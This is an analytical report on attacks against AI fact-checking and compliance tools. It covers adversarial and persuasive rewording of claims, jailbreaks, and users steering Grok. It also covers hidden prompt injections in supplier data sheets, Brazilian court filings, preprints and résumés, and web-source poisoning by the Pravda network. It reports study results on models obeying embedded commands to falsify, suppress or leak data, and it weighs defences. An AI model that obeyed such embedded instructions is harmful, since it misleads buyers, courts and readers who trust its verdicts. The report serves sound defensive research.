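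However, the final test rejected many flipped verdicts in one experiment on the stand-in, where Ou and colleagues switched off the check on meaning during refinement. The attack flipped 43.3% of verdicts, and the final test rejected nearly half of those flips, leaving 23.1% of verdicts flipped. With the check on, the attack flipped 42.1%, and 36.6% remained after the test. Changed meaning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy, but the 25-point drop for DEFAME is best read as an upper estimate.

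A successful attack would be hard to spot for a reader who hadn't seen the original, because the tool's explanation changed along with its verdict and still addressed the claim. Ou and colleagues suggest training models on pairs of plain and reworded claims, or checking the tool's interpretation and search queries before it uses them, but they tested neither.

### Slogans, flattery and vagueness

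Real disinformation often relies more on rhetoric than on puzzles. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a small language model rewrite claims using techniques that propaganda researchers have catalogued, such as slogans and appeals to popularity. They began with 23 techniques in six groups. An annotator then judged 690 rewritten claims against the correct evidence without seeing the originals. Rewrites that appealed to fear kept the original true or false label in only 7% of cases, because most no longer made a checkable claim. Leite and colleagues dropped eight techniques for reasons like this, leaving 15 in five groups.

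They tested these techniques on FEVER and on FEVEROUS, a related benchmark with longer claims and evidence that includes tables and lists. They first gave the model the correct evidence, to separate the effect on the verdict from the effect on retrieval. Applying a randomly chosen technique lowered the accuracy of their main model, RoBERTa, from 94% to 76% on FEVER and from 89% to 73% on FEVEROUS. Swapping in synonyms, the most damaging of six older attacks, left accuracy at about 85% on both benchmarks.

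The two kinds of error were far from equally common:

| RoBERTa with the correct evidence | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted, random technique | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| False claim accepted, worst of 15 versions | 75.9% | 43.4% |
| True claim rejected, random technique | 39.2% | 44.9% |
| True claim rejected, worst of 15 versions | 100% | 99.9% |

When the evidence is good, persuasive wording alone rarely gets a false claim accepted. It is much more effective at making a true claim look false, so someone who wanted to discredit an accurate report could submit a slanted version of it and publicise the verdict. But the models in this experiment could answer only "true" or "false". A tool that could also answer "not enough evidence" might have used that label for many of the true claims that the rewording had made unclear.

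The worst-case figures need more caution. They assume an attacker who can try all 15 versions of a claim on the model and see how confident it is in each. Even among the techniques that Leite and colleagues kept, about 10% of the annotated rewrites failed the check on meaning. If these failures fell at random, about four claims in five would have at least one faulty version among their 15, and the worst-case attacker could pick it.

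Deliberate vagueness, which the study calls obfuscation, was the most effective technique overall. It got 38% of false claims accepted on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS, where the evidence is fuller. Changing the subject and attacking someone's reputation hardly worked once the model had the evidence, because they leave the false statement intact and the evidence can still contradict it.

Leite and colleagues also measured how rewording a claim affected retrieval, using the share of the needed evidence that appeared among the top five pages. On FEVER, a randomly chosen technique cut that share by 17 percentage points for BM25, which matches words, and by 8 for Contriever, a dense method. Vagueness cut it by about 54 points for BM25 and 44 for Contriever, averaged over both benchmarks. Repeating part of the claim was the second most effective way to get a false claim accepted, but it barely affected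 retrieval because it added few new words to the search.

One of their examples shows why vagueness is so effective. The original claim was that the Malaysian plover, a shorebird, incubates its eggs for 50 days, when the evidence indicates about 30. The rewritten claim, which RoBERTa accepted, was that "the species" incubates them for about a month and a half. This is still false, but it no longer names the bird, so neither a search engine nor a person could find the right page from it. The annotator could judge such claims because the evidence was already in view. Part of the loss in retrieval therefore comes from information the attacker removed, and a well-designed tool would ask which species the claim means or decline to judge it.

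Leite and colleagues conclude that persuasion can make the whole procedure fail, but they didn't feed the retrieved pages into the verdict step, so they didn't measure the effect on a complete tool. Their models had at most about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The stand-in in *DECEIVE-AFC* was more capable and still lost 33 points, but developers have released several generations of models since GPT-4o.

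### Why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak depends on how developers teach a model its rules. According to Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and on human preferences between answers, so that it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless.

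Those aims can conflict. A request can make a forbidden answer look like the helpful one, or present a falsehood as fiction, where honesty doesn't seem to apply. Millière argues that most successful jailbreaks exploit these conflicts. In his view, training teaches a model to respond in certain ways to particular kinds of prompt, but doesn't give it a general ability to work out which aim should take priority. People are better protected because they can stop and think about why someone is asking. He argues that models that reason at length before answering are still less protected than people, and that the reasoning may create new weaknesses.

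For a verification tool, the conflict is between pleasing the user and judging accurately. A jailbroken fact-checker could endorse a falsehood under its own name, and the user could circulate a screenshot of the answer. A compliance tool might skip a check, such as accepting a supplier's word that a part passed its heat test without looking for the test report. The tool might also refuse to answer, which would help anyone who wants a true claim left without a verdict. Odd spelling can sometimes cause a refusal without a jailbreak, as happened with HiSS.

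Millière's argument is about models, but a tool can also enforce rules in ordinary program code, which a user can't override by persuasion. However, Pavlíček and colleagues' checking code relies on the model's ratings of the passages, so a jailbreak that also distorted those ratings would still get through.

Evidence on resistance to jailbreaks is hard to apply to verification tools. Millière wrote in 2025 that developers had no effective way to prevent misuse of even the best models. IBTimes UK's August 2026 article *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* mentions independent tests in which leading models often complied with scripted injection attacks, but it doesn't name the tests or give a rate. Neither source supports an estimate of how often a jailbreak would change a verdict.

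Even a precise success rate for jailbreaks in general might not apply to a fact-checking or compliance tool. Developers train models to refuse requests for hate speech and bomb-making instructions, two of Millière's examples, but a rule such as "never mark a claim as supported without a source" comes from the tool's operator. A model could be very hard to jailbreak into writing hate speech and still be persuaded to break the operator's rule, so an operator would have to test its own rules.

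### Did users steer Grok?

Several well-publicised incidents involve users manipulating Grok, but none clearly shows a user changing its verdict on a checkable claim.

In July 2025, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports. But xAI's own instructions were partly responsible. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the Grok account blamed instructions to match the tone and context of a post, which had led the bot to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered in the thread. People could steer a fact-checking bot with such instructions by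 setting the tone before anyone asked for a check.

Grok's extravagant praise of Musk in November 2025 is even harder to interpret. Daily Dot quotes Musk blaming "adversarial prompting", but Kirschenbaum (2026) notes in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* that many people suspected the training instead. For example, Grok had told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus, which a fact-checker couldn't mark true or false.

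In the August 2026 incident, users wrote false accusations against Musk in their own profiles and asked Grok to repeat the text word for word, IBTimes UK reports. Grok did so in public replies, and screenshots spread. The accusations appeared under Grok's name, but no one had asked it whether they were true.

Grok also makes factual errors without any sign of steering. In July 2025 it misidentified a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Users then repeated the answer and called for the genuine picture to be labelled as misinformation. To show that steering caused an error like this, researchers would need to compare the answer with answers to neutrally worded requests.

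Readers on X usually cannot check Grok's answers from the replies alone. Only 30.4% of the answers in *Fact-check?* named a source or gave a link, and another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. About a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no question, and spot-checks suggested that some users had tagged the bot just to mock the person who posted.

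## What happens when the party under review writes the document the tool reads?

Grok users type directly into the bot, whereas a supplier's text reaches a buyer's compliance tool only through the files the buyer loads into it. The model that applies the buyer's rules reads those files, so the supplier can exploit this by including false statements or instructions to the model.

Suppose a buyer needs a part that withstands 90 degrees, but the supplier's part withstands only 80. The supplier could print 90 in the data sheet, or print 80 and embed an instruction, where people are unlikely to look, that tells any AI to record 90. Either way, the buyer's software records 90. But with the embedded instruction, an engineer who opens the data sheet after a failure sees the correct figure, and the supplier can blame the buyer's software. Unlike a false figure, an embedded instruction can also make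 the tool skip a check or leave a field blank.

### How a sentence in a file becomes an order

Before a model can read a data sheet, a program usually extracts the text from the file and joins it to the operator's instructions. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a briefing from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, point out that nothing in this design enforces a boundary between the text and the instructions. The program can label the document, but the labels are also input, and the model has only learned to give them some weight.

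A spreadsheet stores ordinary text, such as "delete this row", without acting on it. A language model is useful because it responds to requests in plain language, and honest requests can appear in many places. Someone who pastes in a report with a note at the bottom asking for a shorter summary usually wants the model to act on the note. The model has to infer from a request's wording and position who made it, and an attacker can imitate both.

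Extraction also discards a document's appearance. White letters on a white page and letters too small to see both come out as ordinary text. A technical note on AI from TRT-7, a regional labour court in Brazil, lists other places someone could put a command, including attachments, file metadata, comments and images.

### Six kinds of industrial paperwork

The simulated purchasing department was one of six settings in which Watson and colleagues at Purdue University tested embedded instructions. In the other five, language models turned data sheets into standardised product records, summarised chemical hazards, wrote maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, wrote quality-control reports, and assigned customs codes to shipments.

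Real documents of this kind are often confidential, so the researchers used synthetic ones. Each of five models wrote one document per task from a template, and the researchers edited the documents by hand to make them realistic. They added five types of command, either at a random place inside the document or at the end of the prompt. The commands succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

The model mattered most. Attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% on Mistral-7B, all small models that anyone can download. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a model in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series. The type of command also made a large difference:

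| What the command asked for | Range across the six tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace correct information with wrong information (falsify) | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Leave out required information (suppress) | 27–78% | about 63% | 5% |
| Abandon the required format (schema break) | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
| Reveal information that should stay out of the output (exfiltrate) | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |
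| Ignore the original instructions (override) | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |

The suppression figure for GPT-4o follows from its average and its other four rates.

The tasks differed less, ranging from 59.0% for customs codes to 70.4% for both product records and quality control. Suppression was the exception, working in 27% of maintenance trials and 78% of quality-control trials. Watson and colleagues suggest this may be because a gap is more noticeable in some documents than in others.

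Openly telling a model to disregard its instructions worked least often, at 47.7% overall. Developers have had years to train models against such commands. Falsifying commands are harder to train against, because real paperwork is full of revisions and a model that refused every correction would be of little use.

### How many of the successes would help a supplier?

Commands at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for commands inside the document. The gap was widest for suppression commands, at 22 percentage points, while the success rate for override commands was 58% at the end of the prompt and 37% inside the document. But normally only the operator writes at the end of the prompt. A supplier could put text there only by tampering with the buyer's software or getting someone at the buyer to paste it in. The model has good reason to treat a correction there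 as the operator's, and obeying it may be the right response. The 57.0% figure is therefore more relevant to a supplier who controls only a file.

Watson and colleagues suspect that commands at the end work better because they are the last thing the model reads before it answers. If so, a tool that puts the supplier's file after the buyer's instructions gives the supplier some of the same advantage.

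The researchers passed every document to the model as plain text, so the commands were hidden only by their position in the document, and no earlier step could remove them. The 57.0% therefore applies to commands that have reached the model. A complete tool might filter out some commands first, and a person might catch some of the results afterwards.

The scoring is also open to doubt, because a search for telltale text doesn't distinguish a model that obeys an attack from one that reports and quotes it. In one procurement trial, Claude noticed a confidential section that seemed out of place in a vendor's submission and recommended a review. Its warning repeated the internal reference number that the attack was meant to extract. Watson and colleagues reasonably call this a leak, but a buyer who read the warning would be much better off than one whose tool leaked the number without warning.

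Watson and colleagues also didn't check whether the models' ordinary outputs were correct. They ran 150 trials without an attack but don't report how often those outputs lacked a required item. A small model that often drops a field anyway could therefore appear to have obeyed a command to suppress that field.

The number of trials doesn't match the described design either. Six tasks, five documents each, five types of command, three variants of each type, two positions and five models would make 4,500 trials, but the study reports 3,000 and doesn't explain the difference. The 150 trials without an attack match six tasks, five documents and five models, so the missing third must come from the commands or their positions. Using two variants of each type of command instead of three would account for it.

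It also calls its most resistant model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in the list of models and "Claude Sonnet 5" in the results. These would be different products, so a buyer can't tell which one the 10.7% refers to.

The overall rate of 65.1% depends on which models the researchers chose, because the three small models average 86.3% and the two commercial ones 33.3%. Four of the five models also date from 2024 or earlier. The contrast between types of command is more informative, because it appears even in the most resistant models. Claude almost never obeyed the other four types but accepted 45% of the falsifications. The published results don't divide each model's figures by position, so it is unclear how many of those falsifications Claude accepted from inside a document.

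### White text in Brazilian courts

The best-documented real attempts come from Brazil, where courts use AI tools to analyse filings and help draft decisions. On 12 May 2026, a labour judge in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers R$84,250 (about US$16,500), a tenth of the value of their client's claim. Their petition contained white text on a white background instructing any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Galileu, the labour courts' AI assistant, flagged and blocked the text, and the judge ruled after a human check, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*.

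Bush and Gray, among others, describe this as an attempt to manipulate the court's tool. The lawyers deny it. They say the command was meant for the defence that opposing lawyers would write, and that they wanted to protect their client from AI, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. The wording partly fits that account, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. The judge concluded that the command targeted any AI that the opposing party or the court might use, as TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports.

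The command seems to have had no effect on the case. The defendant defaulted, according to OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, so there was no defence for an AI to weaken. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the judge acknowledged there had been no concrete procedural harm and said the fine was meant to teach a lesson. The Pará bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days. They said they would appeal, and one said she hadn't seen the case file before the ruling.

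Lawyers have tried the same thing in higher courts. Brazil's Supreme Court dealt with its first case in September 2026. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", while Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. If Zanin's account is correct, the command could not have influenced his votes through an AI tool.

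On 30 September, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden line that told AI tools to reject all commands, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026). The line contained no argument for the client and, at best, would have stopped the tool from working. The lawyer denied inserting it and said a colleague had given him the finished document to file. His defence raises a practical problem with punishing embedded instructions, because people reuse templates and drafts and may not have written everything they submit.

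Other commands were direct requests for a verdict. In São Paulo, two lawyers ended a defence with a hidden instruction to draft a ruling against the claimant, and a labour court fined them ten times the minimum wage. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), which reports the case, also promotes a company's detection software.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, which hears appeals from across the country, has published the most useful figures on how often filings contain hidden commands. The court opened a police inquiry in May 2026 after finding such commands in its files, and later scanned almost six million filings. Software flagged 116, and people had confirmed 40 of them when the court's president announced the results, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. That is about one filing in 150,000.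 The true number could be higher, because a scan finds only the kinds of concealment its designers thought of.

A person, rather than software, caught at least one known case. In a Connecticut lawsuit, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a litigant without a lawyer put tiny white text in a filing to make any AI favour their side. Someone noticed something odd about the document and looked more closely, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*. The judge compared the text to a private message to the court that the other side couldn't see.

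None of these cases shows a hidden command changing the output of a court's tool. But they can't show that such commands never work, because courts learn mainly about the ones that someone catches.

### Peer review, hiring and advertising

Scientists had tried this the year before. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions asked AI tools for favourable reviews. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot, much as the Parauapebas lawyers said they were protecting their client from AI. But a trap wouldn't need to ask for praise, since the instruction doesn't have to benefit anyone to work. Watson and colleagues mention teachers who catch students using AI by hiding an odd instruction in an assignment.

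Job applicants seem to hide text far more often than lawyers do, but they usually hide claims about themselves rather than commands. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, which found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these contained data, such as invented skills and work history, instead of commands. A filter that searched only for commands would miss most of the manipulation.

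The gap between 1% of résumés and one court filing in 150,000 exists partly because the Brazilian court counted only hidden commands, while the résumé figure is broader. Hidden commands alone could still make up as much as 0.1% of résumés, well over a hundred times the rate in the court's files. Penalties may explain some of this difference, since a lawyer risks a fine and a suspension, while an applicant risks only being rejected.

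In 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that its research team, Unit 42, had found a web page with hidden instructions meant to get an advert approved by an AI review system. This is evidence of a real attempt, but it doesn't establish that any advertising platform's checks failed.

For contract review and customer checks, the public evidence is weaker still. Bush and Gray warn that a competitor could hide commands in a letter or contract so that the recipient's AI overlooks problems. They cite no case of this, and no attack on a bank's customer or money-laundering checks. Most of the damaging attacks they cite involved office and coding assistants. In one, called EchoLeak, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send company data to an outsider without the user doing anything. EchoLeak shows that embedded instructions can work against a widely used product, but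 it was a way to steal data rather than to change the result of a review.

### Writing for machines without giving orders

Companies were adapting their wording to software before chatbots existed. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) examined the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It used the number of automated downloads to estimate how many machines read each company's reports. Companies with more automated downloads produced reports that software could process more easily.

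To find out whether companies also changed their language, the researchers used the 2011 publication of a list of words that carry a negative meaning in financial writing. Two finance scholars, Loughran and McDonald, compiled the list, and investors began using it in software that scores the tone of reports. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on words from the new list, compared with words from an older, general-purpose negative-word list. A company that simply had better news to report would probably have used fewer words from both lists.

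The result shows that companies adjust their writing when they learn how a machine will score it. It doesn't show how well the same approach would work on a language model, because that software only counted words. A supplier who discovers that a compliance tool flags the word "untested" might write that testing is in progress. If that is true, the text contains no hidden command or false statement for the tool to detect. The buyer would have to notice that the supplier had avoided the question, which is easier if the tool requires a specific test result and flags its absence.

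### Design defences and what gets past them

A tool can avoid white text by reading only what is visible on the page. Thomson Reuters says its legal assistant, CoCounsel, does this by converting Word and PDF files into page images and reading them with optical character recognition (OCR), but it provides no test of this claim. Bush and Gray suggest a related method, in which a program compares the text a person would see with the text the software extracts and flags anything that appears only in the extracted text. They advise sending flagged files to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, because scanned documents and accessibility features also use invisible text.

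Neither method stops a command that a person could see but probably won't, such as a sentence on page 140 of an appendix. OCR also reads words inside pictures, which ordinary extraction skips. A technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice, CNJ (2026), includes text extracted by OCR among the material that can carry hidden commands. In most of the résumés with hidden text, the applicant could evade the filter by moving the invented skills into plain view.

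Another approach is to separate instructions from data. In the simplest version, the operator labels the document as untrusted and tells the model not to obey anything in it. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports that the Superior Court of Justice says its system, STJ Logos, has specific commands against such tricks and further layers of security. The court says these neutralised the attempts it found, but it is judging its own system, and a model may still follow instructions in the document despite a command in the prompt.

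A stricter version limits what the model that reads the document can do. The model might extract only the temperature rating, while ordinary code compares the rating with the buyer's rule and gives the verdict. An embedded instruction to mark the part compliant would have no effect, because the model doesn't decide compliance. An instruction to report a rating of 90 instead of 80 would still work, so separation is weakest against falsification, the type of command that succeeded most often at Purdue.

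Fixed output fields have a similar gap. Watson and colleagues included a rule against extra fields in their format, and they think it helped against commands to break the format. Those commands still succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials, apparently because the rule was only part of what the model read. A program that checks each record and rejects any with the wrong fields would be much harder to get past, since no wording in the supplier's file can change the program. But the program would still accept a wrong temperature in the temperature field.

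Restricting every field to a number or a fixed label would also have stopped Claude from repeating the confidential reference in its warning, but it would have left Claude nowhere to put the warning. In another trial, Claude used the same free-text field to report that it had ignored an attempt to change a quoted price from $11,040 to one cent, which a buyer would want to know. A tool could show such notes only to a reviewer and keep them away from other software.

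Bush and Gray write that no current model-level technique reliably stops a determined attacker. They recommend limiting the damage instead, by giving the tool as little access as possible and requiring a person to confirm important decisions. For a compliance tool, the damage is usually a wrong verdict, so confirmation only helps if the reviewer looks at more than the tool's summary. A reviewer who opened the data sheet would see the true figure of 80 degrees and catch an embedded instruction, but if the sheet gave a false figure, reading it would not reveal the error.

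Cross-checking against independent records is the only one of these defences that deals with both hidden commands and visible lies. If the laboratory sends its test report directly to the buyer, a program can compare the temperature in it with the one in the supplier's file and detect a mismatch, whatever caused it, including an honest typing error. A test certificate that the supplier forwards is much weaker evidence, because the supplier could have altered it or added a command to it. The laboratory's report must also cover the same version of the same part. For many facts in a supplier's file, such as how a factory stores its chemicals, there may be no independent record, and the buyer would have to send an inspector. If a tool looks for its second source on the open web, the supplier may be able to write that too.

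## Are the sources that AI tools consult already being poisoned?

Many fact-checking tools look for evidence on the open web, where some publishers produce propaganda in bulk. The best-documented example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Researchers agree that AI chatbots sometimes cite the network, but disagree about how often it changes their answers and whether its owners built it for that purpose.

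### What the Pravda network publishes

The network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. By April 2026 NewsGuard had counted 370 sites, 286 of them active, according to bb.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026).

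The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites copy and translate nearly all of this from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German edition. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, she found that 80% of the sources were Telegram channels, some run by state media such as RT and others by obscure accounts. The German edition has published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but in June 2026 it averaged about 100 a day.

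NewsGuard had found 207 separate provably false claims on the network by early 2025. Many of them appear in several articles and languages, so the count doesn't show what share of the network's output is false.

### Human readers or chatbots?

The main evidence that the network targets machines is that few people read it. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The sites also use search engine optimisation and give web crawlers a full directory of their pages. John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia and runs fake local news sites there, told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

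None of this proves what the network's owners intend. A site can have few readers because its content is poor, and ordinary news sites also optimise for search engines. Dougan was describing a strategy, and NewsGuard presents no evidence that he runs the network. The network started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its founders probably didn't build it for chatbots, although its purpose may have changed since.

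The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text in order to influence language models. Its own researchers attribute only a "potential intent" to the network in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They argue that a campaign to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the network translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They also warn that the people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

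The evidence of intent is stronger for other campaigns. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that leaked documents from 2026 about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, describe a plan for tens of thousands of clone websites whose content would also reach language models. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake US think tank with Israeli funding that published about 100 reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. The Guardian called it an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, found that the Israeli government had paid the advertising firm behind the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These cases show that people are trying to influence chatbots, but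 not that they have succeeded.

### Live search and training data

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer by two routes. The chatbot may retrieve it through web search while answering, which is source poisoning in the usual sense. Or a developer may include it in the model's training data, where it could affect answers without any search. A link in an answer shows that the search found the page, but a claim learned in training comes with no such link, so the second route is much harder to study.

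In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, the digital forensics unit of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched for the network's pages in Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web that many developers use to train AI models. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items, so 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002% of a release even if it held them all. But they could be a much larger share of the available text on a subject that few others write about.

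A page in the archive doesn't necessarily reach a model, because developers filter what they take from it. DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned Pravda articles, because its test model, Llama 3.1 405B, learned from data up to December 2023, before the network published most of its content. DFRLab instead gave the model the first sentence of older propaganda articles to see whether it would produce the rest. The model completed an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. It failed to do so for articles from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. The archive's copies of pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, were mostly empty, because the network's sites load their text in a way that the archive's crawler can't read.

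DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". Its experiment supports this for some texts, but a model that can complete an article won't necessarily present the article's claims as true. For example, it could finish a well-known hoax from its opening line and still label it a hoax when a user asks.

DFRLab also repeats a common misreading of a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute. It writes that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise a model's answers, and Centrum.cz writes that they are enough to get a piece of information into a model. In the study's main experiment, the documents contained a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish, not false claims, whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt, and otherwise behaved normally. A rare phrase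 has almost no other uses in the training data, so nothing counteracts what the model learns about it, whereas a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else written on the subject. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many propaganda articles it would take to change a model's answer about a news event. DFRLab also describes the study's largest models, with 13 billion parameters, as "very large", but the Llama model in DFRLab's own test has about 30 times as many.

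A benchmark that the Institute of the Estonian Language released in 2026 comes closer to measuring what models have learned about Russian narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute tested 60 models in three languages, using 75 questions that covered 14 narratives. The models had no web search, according to AI Directory, so the test provides little evidence about live retrieval. Newer models did better. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 88.9, while the best model from 2024 averaged 73.1 and would rank in the bottom third of the 2026 models. If propaganda in the training data is making models worse, other improvements have so far outweighed it. Anthropic's models took the top places, but another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers.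 Disinformation experts checked its scoring, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of favouritism.

### The chatbot audits

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit made the Pravda network widely known. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. For each claim, NewsGuard wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 18.22% gave no real answer and 48.22% debunked it.

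Only 56 answers (12%) linked to false stories on the network's sites, and some of those debunked the claim. At least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim therefore contained no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains part of the gap. But the network copies its material, so a chatbot could have found the claim on RT or social media instead. The audit shows that chatbots repeated claims that appeared on the network, but not that they would have answered correctly without it.

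NewsGuard's August 2025 audit covered false claims in the news more generally. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35%, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The share of correct debunks therefore rose too, from 51% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling in the title.

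Comparing single months is also risky, because NewsGuard tests different claims each month. In June 2025, 28% of answers were false, according to NewsGuard (2025), and in July 20% were, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The 15-point rise in August probably has more to do with the choice of claims than with any change in the chatbots. The results for individual chatbots are less certain still. Euronews (2025) reports that each chatbot was tested on ten claims with three prompts each, so Claude's 10%, the lowest rate that The Decoder lists, represents three false answers out of 30.

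NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. On 10 March 2025, four days after publishing the first audit, it launched a service that supplies AI companies with lists of false claims and propaganda sites and tests their products. In the launch announcement, NewsGuard (2025) cites the audit as evidence of the problem. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but NewsGuard also chose the claims, wrote the prompts and scored the answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticise it for not publishing its full prompts and coding scheme. NewsGuard says it gives researchers newer claims and prompts on request.

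Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. In the NDR journalists' test, chatbots cited the network for two of 30 queries.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their supporters. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each claim. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied the claims and fact-checks, and NPR analysed the answers.

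Hovhannisyan and colleagues tested four free chatbots on seven false narratives about Armenia for CivilNet, an Armenian news organisation. Their article opens with the narrative that produced the most wrong answers to neutral questions. When asked whether internationally famous artists had criticised the Armenian prime minister, the chatbots wrongly answered "yes" in 11 of 24 cases. Across the other six narratives, they gave one wrong answer to a neutral question in about 144 attempts.

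| Test | Date | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 15 claims; neutral, leading and malign prompts | 450 | 33% false, 18% no answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% false; 8% cited the network |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 claims; neutral, leading and malign prompts | about 300 | 35% false, 0% no answer |
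| NDR, as reported by Centrum.cz | 2026 | 30 queries | 30 | 2 cited the network |
| NPR | July 2026 | 15 claims; neutral and leading questions | 180 | about 75% debunked, the rest false or muddled |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | 2026 | 7 narratives; neutral, leading and role-play prompts in 3 languages | 504 | 7.2% propaganda on neutral prompts, 4.2% on leading, 53.3% on role-play |

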